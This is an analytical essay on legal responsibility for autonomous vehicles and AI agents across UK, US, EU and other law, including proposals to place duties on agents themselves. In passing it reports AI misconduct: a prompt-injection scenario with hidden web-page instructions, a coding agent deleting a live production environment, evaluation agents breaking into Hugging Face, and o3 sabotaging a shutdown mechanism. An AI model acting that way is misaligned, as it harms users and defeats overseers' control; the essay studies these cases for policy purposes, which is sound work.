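California's Assembly Bill 1777 applies from 1 July 2026. Under it, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can investigate a company and restrict or suspend its permit to operate.

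Under California law, a company that fits autonomous technology to a car built by someone else counts as the manufacturer. Waymo, not Jaguar, is therefore responsible for how Waymo's Jaguars drive. The rule resembles Article 25 of the EU AI Act in moving responsibility to whoever made the decisive change, but it does not require anyone to determine what the original maker foresaw.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring the responsible organisation to be named before the car is on the road. A vehicle must first pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The Secretary of State for Transport can then authorise it, and the authorisation must name an authorised self-driving entity. This can be the carmaker or the software developer, as long as it is of good repute, financially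 sound and capable of carrying out its duties.

The entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test for as long as the authorisation lasts. It is therefore responsible if a software update makes the car drive badly, whoever wrote the code. The regulator can order the entity to take corrective action or provide redress, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

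Under the Act, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", also generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly signals them to. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and respond to problems such as breakdowns. The full system is not yet running, and the government has planned to introduce it in the second half of 2027.

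### Which organisation has to answer

| Text | Duty-bearer | Trigger | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Development and use operators | High-impact use, training computation or, for foreign firms, size | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China's generative AI measures | Service provider | Offering the service to the public | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
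| Brazil's bill | Developer, distributor and applier | Risk of the use | Data protection authority, with industry regulators |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developer and deployer | Material influence on a consequential decision | Attorney general |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Deploying an agent | None, as it is voluntary |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | Authorisation of the vehicle | Secretary of State for Transport |
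| California's notices | Manufacturer | Alleged traffic violation in autonomous mode | Police, then the Department of Motor Vehicles |

Britain's approach makes it clearest who is responsible, because an official document names the company before anything goes wrong. California's is nearly as clear. China's measures also give the authorities one obvious company to hold responsible when a public chatbot produces illegal content, even if several companies were involved.

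Colorado's law states each duty clearly but divides the duties between the developer and the deployer. Only the deployer is responsible if an applicant gets no explanation, but a discrimination claim may involve both companies and a dispute over each one's share of the responsibility. Brazil's bill would also divide duties among several roles. South Korea's Act is the least certain of the three because a court could reject the ministry's view of who counts as an operator.

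The British design for self-driving cars would be hard to extend to AI in general. It works because every self-driving car needs permission to use the roads, so the state can refuse until a company accepts responsibility. Nobody needs permission to connect a language model to an email account, and requiring it for every such agent would overwhelm any regulator. Requiring permission might be feasible for a few dangerous uses, such as agents that control power grids, where the operators already need licences.

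Korea's general AI law overlaps with one of these specialised systems, its vehicle laws. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses besides highly automated cars currently count as high-impact AI. But the decree under the Act exempts operators from some or all of their duties for self-driving cars that comply with the vehicle laws.

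## Do AI agents fall between the roles these laws define?

A self-driving taxi usually has one company behind it. An AI agent that searches the web, reads email and acts on what it finds may contain parts from several companies, and a customer can add more after buying it. Legislators negotiated most of the EU AI Act before such agents were in common use.

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. But it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

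*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar result by taking each part of the definition of an AI system in turn. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks permission before every action and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers an agent that builds up a memory, and influence on an environment covers one that sends emails or changes a database.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents in principle. They call it "artifact-centric" because it assumes that risks belong to a particular model or system, can be assessed at a fixed time, and can be assigned to a known set of companies. But an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change later. They conclude that the problem is "regulatory fit" rather than scope.

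A rule can cover AI agents without suiting them well. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including agents, to have a stop button or something similar. But Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that an agent may place an order or complete a payment that nobody can undo. The provider could comply with the rule, and the user could still press the button too late to stop the transaction.

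Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which control over an agent and knowledge about it are split among several companies, so none of them sees the whole risk. The Act gives each company a role, but it assumes that a company near the end of the supply chain can manage the risks using information from the companies before it.

### A recruiter and three suppliers

Suppose a recruitment firm buys a general office agent. One company trained the model. A second sells the agent under its own name and wrote the orchestration software, which breaks a goal into steps, calls the model and runs the tools. A third supplies the tools for searching the web and looking up professional profiles.

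The recruiter connects the agent to its email, calendar and applicant database, then tells the agent to find the five best candidates for an accounting job, invite them to interviews and turn down everyone else. The example treats the EU's high-risk rules as if they already applied.

The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The software seller, not the developer, is the provider of the agent, which is an AI system, because it put the agent on the market under its own name. The tool supplier is a provider only if one of its tools is itself an AI system, and then only of that tool. The recruiter is a deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority.

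The recruiter may also be a provider, depending on what the software seller wrote about the agent before the sale.

| Company | EU role if the seller left recruitment open | EU role if the seller clearly ruled recruitment out | Role under a law for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | Provider of the model | Large developer, if it meets the thresholds |
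| Software seller | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a system that is not high-risk | None |
| Tool supplier | None | None | None |
| Recruiter | Deployer | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | None |

The recruiter's use is almost certainly high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails as high-risk. A co-author's summary of the paper adds that an agent with the same design would face only transparency rules if it summarised meeting notes. Having an employee approve each rejection would not change the recruiter's classification, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool as high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person decides (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

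The recruiter's role could change again after the purchase, for example if an employee connects the agent to a background-check service. As with the bank that retrained its credit scorer, the recruiter becomes the provider if the seller did not foresee the change and the new tool affects the agent's compliance. A firm with no engineers could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation by changing the agent's settings.

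In this case, the Act assigns a role to everyone except the tool supplier, but it is less effective at giving the duties to a company that can carry them out.

### The same agent under a law for large developers

A law like California's SB 53 might cover the model developer, but it does not cover the software seller, the tool supplier or the recruiter, whatever they add to the agent. Applying it does not require deciding who is the provider or the deployer.

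This makes the duty-bearer easy to identify, and the recruiter's choices on the settings page cannot change who it is. But the developer's duties concern catastrophes such as mass casualties, so they do not help an accountant whom the agent wrongly rejected. If the software seller switched to a small model from a developer below the thresholds, no company in the example would have any duties.

A defender of these laws could fairly reply that they were never meant to govern hiring. Colorado, for instance, has a separate law on consequential decisions that covers employers using AI. The hiring example shows only that a law for large developers cannot regulate every use of AI by itself, and few of its supporters would dispute that.

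### Purposes fixed in advance

A general agent fits awkwardly into a law that classifies systems by their intended purpose, because it is sold for almost any use. Classifying systems in advance was difficult even before agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study in which nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI could not be conclusively classified, although the study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final.

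Until recently it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing its agent as an office assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make this much harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

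Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's other material promotes it. The Commission would also look at instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing.

The draft largely closes the gap for the recruiter's agent. A seller that advertises an agent for "any office task" would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the recruiter would be only a deployer. The co-author's summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes much the same choice for companies that sell general agent platforms: restrict high-risk uses by contract and technical means, or design for the most demanding foreseeable use.

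However, most sellers will probably choose the restriction. The draft guidelines therefore encourage them to write an exclusion that, under Article 25(2), also releases them from helping a customer who ignores it. The recruiter could then owe a provider's duties without having the documents it needs, like the bank with its letter-summarising assistant.

The draft may also go further than the Act allows. The Commission acknowledges that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability to decide what that purpose includes. The best defence of this approach is that a seller who advertises an agent for everything has in effect specified every use. This argument is persuasive for an agent marketed to personnel departments, but less so for one whose seller never mentioned hiring.

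The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation. They are still a draft with no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

Even the final version could not deal with harm outside the listed uses. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. *AI Agents Under EU Law* does not classify coding agents as high-risk in general. The danger came from what the agent had permission to delete, which better rules on describing its purpose would not have changed.

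### Agents that meet without a common provider

Companies increasingly build systems from several agents that divide the work. The draft guidelines, as quoted by the AI governance software company Enzai, treat such a combination "as a single AI system" for high-risk classification if the agents' linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A seller therefore cannot avoid the rules by using one agent to read CVs, another to score them and a third to write the emails.

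The draft guidelines classify the combination without identifying its provider. If one company assembled and sold all three agents, it is clearly the provider. If the recruiter bought them from three sellers and linked them itself, the recruiter is the most likely provider, because it put the combination into service for its own use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25, which may settle the question.

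A provider is harder to find when agents meet by chance. If job applicants also use agents, an applicant's agent might send in a CV, answer questions from the recruiter's agent and rewrite the CV after every rejection. No company assembles or sells the two agents as a pair. Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the draft covers agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose but misses risks that arise between agents under separate control.

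Nugteren supports this with an experiment in which two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined but in under 3% when used separately. This is good evidence that testing each model alone can miss a danger. However, the paper's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates that the experiment was about deliberate misuse, so it is weaker evidence about how agents interact when no one is misusing them.

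The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with other systems. But each provider can examine only the interactions it can see, and none has to share its findings with the others. In the example, the seller of the recruiter's software and the maker of the applicant's agent each see only their own side of the exchange.

Investigators would also struggle to trace a failure to its source. Nugteren cites research from 2025 in which the best AI system identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the step at which it went wrong 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The experts had full access to the logs, which no single company would have in the recruitment example.

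The reporting rules divide the evidence further, because model providers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues propose pooling this information in the AI Office or another central body, and Nugteren proposes giving agents verifiable identifiers so that investigators can tell which ones were involved. Both proposals would help establish what happened, but someone would still have to decide which company should have prevented it.

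### Tool suppliers

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that tool suppliers may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem. Tools largely determine what an agent can do, but the companies that make them are often neither model providers nor system providers.

Third-party suppliers fall outside the roles, but Article 25(4) of the Act still requires them to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The company that provides the profile service could therefore have to tell the software seller how often its records are wrong, if the seller needs this information to comply.

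The web search service is more difficult, because the agent may choose a website or service only while it is working. CERRE points out that the provider would find it very hard to get a written agreement with such a service, which may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Many of these services are free to use, but they usually fall outside the exemption for free and open-source tools because their owners do not release them under an open-source licence.

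CERRE would limit the duty in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would then collect information from their own suppliers, and so on up the chain. CERRE produced the paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers of digital services would benefit from a narrow duty. The practical argument is still sound, because a search engine cannot sign an agreement with every company whose agent might send it a query.

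The drawback of CERRE's approach is that the search service would have no duties, even if its results decided who got the job. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction on a personal web page telling AI agents to rank the applicant first. The search service returns the page, the agent follows the instruction, and the recruiter invites the wrong candidate. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a real attack of this kind, in which hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to steal its user's login details.

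In the recruitment example, the software seller can best prevent this, because it decides how the agent treats text from outside and what the agent can do afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing such limits outside the model. For example, an agent that only summarises emails should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them, because telling the model not to delete anything is not a security control. A provider that follows this advice depends less on the tool supplier's cooperation, but it still cannot correct a profile service that returns the wrong person's record.

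### Behaviour that changes after release

An agent that remembers earlier tasks may behave differently in its sixth month than it did when the provider assessed it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts such changes by how they relate to the Act's concept of a substantial modification:

- Expected adaptation, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
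- Continued learning, in which the model's parameters change after release, may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it.
- Emergent drift includes new ways of using tools, lasting shifts in memory and ways of evading oversight. A provider that cannot detect such drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If that is correct, the Act covers these agents and would keep them off the market once the high-risk rules apply. The conclusion is limited to untraceable drift, and a provider can try to trace drift by keeping records of an agent's memory, monitoring its behaviour and comparing it with the original assessment.

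Responsibility is less clear when nobody decided on the change. Suppose the agent learns from the recruiter's choices and gradually starts to favour graduates of two universities. The software seller built the memory and the recruiter supplied the choices, but neither set out to change the ranking. Nugteren notes that the Act treats modifications as separate events rather than continuous adaptation. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification, and using an agent as intended hardly seems to qualify. The software seller would probably remain the provider, which makes sense because it chose to include a memory.

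The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines would be most useful if they specified how much an agent's behaviour can change before the provider has to reassess it.

Regulators also have trouble tracking such changes. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act relies heavily on information companies submit before a product goes on the market. Providers must update their documents later, but can generally do so through periodic reports, which may miss a change that happens over a few weeks.

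### Before release and below the threshold

Agents can cause harm before anyone sells them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development.

The Act partly covers this period, because the duty to notify the Commission of a model above the computing threshold can arise during training. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also submit a framework for managing risks. They test how their models behave as agents by giving them tools and supporting software. The code has 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

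The report on a model's test results is due only around the time the model is released. The AI Office might therefore know for months that a powerful model exists without seeing evidence of how it behaves when given tools and a goal.

The gap is narrower for high-risk systems. If the software seller tested its recruitment agent on real applicants before launch, national authorities would oversee the test. If it used the finished agent to hire its own staff, it would have a provider's duties because it would be putting a high-risk system into service for its own use. The gap therefore mainly concerns powerful models that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

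Small developers may go uncovered mainly under laws with a size threshold, which the EU's high-risk rules do not have. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the California and New York laws for focusing on large developers, which may leave out highly capable agents from smaller organisations. The criticism is fair, though those laws also use a computing threshold, so a small company can fall outside them because its model is too small or because its revenue is too low.

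The EU's computing threshold for systemic risk has a similar weakness. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if officials find out about the model themselves, because its developer doesn't have to notify them.

### Two wider surveys

Osmond and Jego attribute much of the problem to the definitions. They derive a technical definition from the documentation of six companies that develop agents, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, and use it to assess eleven frameworks. They find that regulators confuse a model's capability with the software around it, describe statistical prediction as reasoning, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, autonomy begins when software runs a model in a loop, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again.

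Their emphasis on the surrounding software is valuable because, in the recruitment example, the connection to the email account matters more to a rejected applicant than the size of the model. But the survey is weaker evidence than its count of eleven suggests. Only the EU AI Act is a statute. The others include voluntary principles, guidance for public servants and an academic proposal for AI agents that obey treaties, and several were not meant to define agents.

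Osmond and Jego's definition also has some of the faults they find in others. It describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning", although they criticise the UK's data protection regulator for similar language. It requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. An agent that needs approval for every email is less autonomous than one that needs none, even if both run in the same kind of loop.

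They also contradict themselves on whether a provider can foresee what an agent will do. They argue that all of an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable when criticising the EU AI Act, but that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose when criticising the UK regulator. The second argument is closer to the truth. The software seller cannot predict which candidate the agent will contact first, but it can predict that an agent with access to email might send a message to the wrong person.

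Their claim that the roles of provider and deployer collapse is also too strong. Their example is a deployer that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Under the Act, that company has built an AI system and put it into service for its own use, so it is the system's provider. But if the use is not high-risk, the provider has few duties, no matter how much damage the agent could do to the database.

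*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides AI systems into eight layers, from source data and the model to memory, tools and actions, and compares how far six regulatory regimes cover them.

Darapaneni and colleagues say the vocabulary behind their layers is their own, not an established taxonomy, so a comparison using other layers might reach different results. But they make a useful distinction between permission to see data and permission to use a tool or take an action. The recruiter could let its agent read the applicant database without letting it send rejections, and a law that controlled only access to data would not cover whether the agent could send them.

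### Which drafting choice leaves which gap

Some of the six gaps exist because a law is built around products, and some because it is built around companies. Two would remain under either approach.

| Gap | Artifact-centred drafting | Actor-centred drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes fixed in advance | Yes, if the trigger is the intended use | No, because the purpose does not decide who is covered |
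| Agents with no common provider | Yes, because each provider assesses its own system | Yes, because each company manages its own risks |
| Tool suppliers | Mostly, because the duty depends on a contract | Yes, unless the supplier is covered for another reason |
| Changes after release | Yes, if the main check comes before sale | Less so, if the company has to report continuously |
| Testing and internal use | Yes, if the trigger is placing a product on the market | No, if the duties cover the company's research |
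| Small developers | Only if the trigger is a computing threshold | Yes, if the trigger is size or spending |

The actor-centred column describes what such a law could do, but existing laws do less. For example, SB 53 requires developers to publish risk summaries when they release a model, although it also requires regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use. Even continuous reporting by the model's developer would not reveal that the recruiter's copy of the agent had started to favour two universities, because the developer does not run that copy.

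Combining the two approaches would close most of the gaps in the table. A law could supervise large developers as companies, including their research, and separately regulate high-risk uses regardless of the seller's size. But the applicant's agent and the recruiter's agent would still have no common provider, and the search service would still have no workable duty.

The most promising idea for those two gaps is to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues mention this only briefly. A legislature could place a duty on whoever gives an agent access to something that can affect other people. In the recruitment example, the software seller would be responsible for the tools it included, and the recruiter for connecting the agent to its email and applicant database. Each would have to limit what its own agent could do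 in response to the agent at the other end of the conversation, without having to know who made that agent.

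## Could the law place duties on an AI agent itself?

Every duty described so far falls on a person or an organisation. A minority of legal scholars think the law should also place some duties on the agents themselves, because agents increasingly take decisions that nobody reviews. Courts and governments have mostly rejected the idea, although a bill now before the US Senate lists duties that an agent "shall" carry out.

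### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register that gave each robot a number. The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status as "electronic persons", who would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

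The Commission never proposed such a law. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that robots were not like companies, which have people to represent and direct them.

An expert group advising the European Commission concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could be held liable for harm the systems caused. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims. Those funds would in effect cap compensation, and victims would then sue to try to get money from the owner anyway.

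The European Parliament reversed its position in October 2020 with a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. UNESCO's member states rejected legal personality for AI a year later.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

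In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

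The decision does not bind other courts, and "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of the airline's argument, a phrase the airline itself may not have used. But the case shows that the company would benefit if its chatbot were liable for its own statements. Air Canada would have kept the money, and Moffatt would have had a claim against software that owned nothing.

### Duties without rights

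*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law can separate the rights and duties that make up legal personality. The law already protects young children while expecting much less of them than of adults. The paper proposes the reverse for AI agents, with a new category of "legal actor" that has duties but need not have any rights. The law would treat an agent's actions as its own and judge them against its duties.

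Earlier writers usually imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool with the example of a knife. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if it could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

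The proposal also draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents must still obey the law when acting for someone else. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders has still committed fraud. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also considers agency law useful for deciding who is liable when a shopping agent exceeds its authority, but warns against anthropomorphising AI systems.

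A law-following agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. If the recruiter from the earlier example told its agent to reject every applicant over 50, the agent would refuse wherever that was unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an agent built only to obey would not, and immunity rules often protect governments and their staff from lawsuits.

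O'Keefe and colleagues would achieve this mainly through design. The law would require the people and companies that develop and direct agents to ensure that the agents follow the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The proposal is less radical than it first appears, because although the agent's duty determines what it must refuse to do, a state would enforce that duty against whoever built or deployed an agent that did not refuse. In the terms used here, the rule describes the agent's conduct, but a person or organisation still bears the duty. Article 12 of the EU AI Act has much the same structure, although it requires only a logging function, not obedience to whole areas of law.

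O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that giving AI agents legal duties without rights has an ugly precedent in the legal treatment of enslaved people. They reject slavery as a model for anything, and they doubt that a society that relied on AI agents as legal actors could withhold rights from them indefinitely.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the idea to international law in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025). States would agree on a treaty and deploy agents designed to refuse instructions that breached it. A military agent might refuse to attack another country's power grid. The treaty would still bind the states. Its value would depend on whether each state could check that its rivals' agents had this design. That would be difficult if a government could secretly replace one agent with another.

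### Would a fiction work as well?

A law-following AI agent may not need real legal duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law to telling cows to follow it, because no law currently applies to either. One solution is to impose actual duties on AI agents, and the other is a legal fiction under which an agent "breaks the law" if it does something that would have been illegal for a human.

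Legislators have already applied human legal standards to an AI model's conduct. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted some harms as critical if a model caused them through conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. The bill placed all its duties on developers.

O'Keefe prefers actual duties for three main reasons. First, agents may soon do things no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing them. Second, the fiction would not work for a law written only for AI, because no human could break it. Third, employers are liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong, so applying that rule to AI requires an agent that can commit one.

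The first reason is the strongest, although courts would also need time to develop standards for actual duties. The other two are weaker because a legislature can write an AI-specific rule as a requirement for the company that builds the agent, as the EU has done, and can make the company liable without first finding the agent at fault. Actual duties on the agent might make the law tidier, but the company's duty would provide most of the protection.

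### An offender with no money

O'Keefe and colleagues rely on how the agent is designed, which largely avoids the problem that an agent has no money to pay a fine. Hadfield (2026), by contrast, thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will eventually need agents that people can sue directly. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, she accepts that such agents would have to hold assets or insurance.

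*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for penalising agents. It compares an agent with a Walmart employee who commits murder at work. Punishing only Walmart would be perverse, because the company often could not have known what the employee planned, while the employee could have chosen not to do it. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent can't review each of its decisions without losing the benefit of having an agent.

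They think a penalty can work on any agent that pursues a goal and recognises that losing money or computing power would make the goal harder to reach, even if the agent is not conscious or afraid. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change.

That supports the claim that models take a penalty into account when they know about it, but deterring a working agent is harder. The agent would have to expect someone to catch it, and the penalty would have to arrive while it still had a goal to protect. Because a lawsuit can take years and an agent may exist for only an afternoon, the deterrence argument is more convincing for future agents that run businesses for long periods than for one that books a flight and shuts down.

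*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, so AI agents acting at superhuman speed and scale could follow every law and still cause serious harm.

### Which agent did it?

A court would have to identify the responsible AI agent before it could penalise it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent launches 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

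In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 carried out the attack, according to METR's findings as reported by Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents were parallel copies of models that OpenAI was testing. If the law placed the duty on the agents, a court would have to decide whether to count about 700 offenders, one group, or one offender for each model, a choice it would not face if the duty fell on OpenAI.

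Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an agent's action to the human or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Every law that regulates agents through their owners needs this. Only a law that penalises agents themselves needs "thick" identification, which tells agents apart by their goals.

The paper explains the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing because the other carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

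For AI, it is hard to know which case applies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more when the researchers told them they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the models may have been reacting to the more dramatic wording, so the result is a weak basis for deciding whom to punish.

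### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital key, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as one to spend up to $100. A bank or seller could check the permission without knowing which copy of an AI was using it. Whatever an agent did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's action, and the A-corp would pay from its own assets for any harm.

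The A-corp would also outlast the agents inside it, so a court could still penalise it after they shut down. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because a disloyal agent could waste the A-corp's money. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave more like single agents with consistent goals.

The scheme is ingenious, but it places the duty on an organisation. It also works best for purchases and contracts, where the other side can demand a valid key. An agent breaking into a computer has no reason to show one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and suggest making A-corps compulsory, enforced through controls on access to markets and computing power.

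The expert group's 2019 objection also applies to A-corps, because Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability. An owner who put $10,000 into an A-corp would normally lose no more than that, even if its agents caused $1 million in damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would still be liable for their own negligence or for directing the wrongdoing. Courts could also hold them personally liable if they had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud. If these safeguards proved inadequate, legislators could remove the limit.

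Those exceptions would help some victims, but each requires a lawsuit about the owner's conduct, which the A-corp was supposed to make less important. The objection is weaker against law-following AI, because O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent's duties to add to those of developers and users, and their proposal would not limit owners' liability.

### A register of agents

Hadfield starts with how the law treats companies. A company registers with the state and names someone who can receive legal papers, so a person can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. A supplier who contracts with an AI agent may have no such record to consult and may not know who sent the agent.

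She proposes that governments require agents to have public, lasting and traceable identities, recorded in a register. If the law made the user or developer responsible, the register would link each agent to that person or company. If the law let people sue agents directly, the register would also record the agent's assets and obligations. Registration could therefore begin before legislators settled whether agents should have duties of their own.

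Hadfield would also require anyone dealing with an agent to check that its registration was valid. A regulator could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which would quickly destroy its economic value. This penalty works on an agent with no money, but an owner could copy a banned agent and register the copy under a new name. The register would therefore have to track owners as well as agents.

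### Whom the AI AGENT Act binds

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act appears to place duties directly on agents. According to his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, agents "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". The bill concerns "custodial user agents", software that a user authorises to shop, post or manage accounts on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as the user.

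The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, has a section called "Duties of a custodial user agent". It requires the agent to protect the user's data, keep real-time records, follow the user's directions, act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and not benefit itself at the user's expense. Users cannot waive these duties, even by accepting the terms of service.

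Each duty has the agent as its grammatical subject, but the rest of the draft shows who would have to comply.

| Part of the draft | Whom or what it names |
|---|---|
| Duties of loyalty, care and record-keeping | The agent |
| Taking reasonable measures to make the agent comply | The provider |
| Registering with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The provider |
| Losing that registration | The provider |
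| Losing access to a platform | The agent |
| Penalties under the FTC Act | "Any person" who violates the duties |

Under the draft, the provider is whoever operates or offers the agent, including a user who runs one privately. The draft defines an agent as software and does not make it a legal person, so any fine for breaching the duty of loyalty would fall on the provider. The ban on benefiting the agent also makes little sense unless it covers the provider, because the software has no money of its own. Warner's summary describes an FTC registry of agents, but the draft registers their providers.

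The draft's wording still leaves a gap. It attributes an agent's violations to its provider if they form "a pattern or practice". If an agent buys the wrong $3,000 laptop once, despite its provider's reasonable measures to prevent this, the agent may have broken its duty of care, but it is unclear whether the FTC could fine anyone. However, another clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, apparently even once. Article 16 of the EU AI Act avoids the gap because it does not require a pattern of failures.

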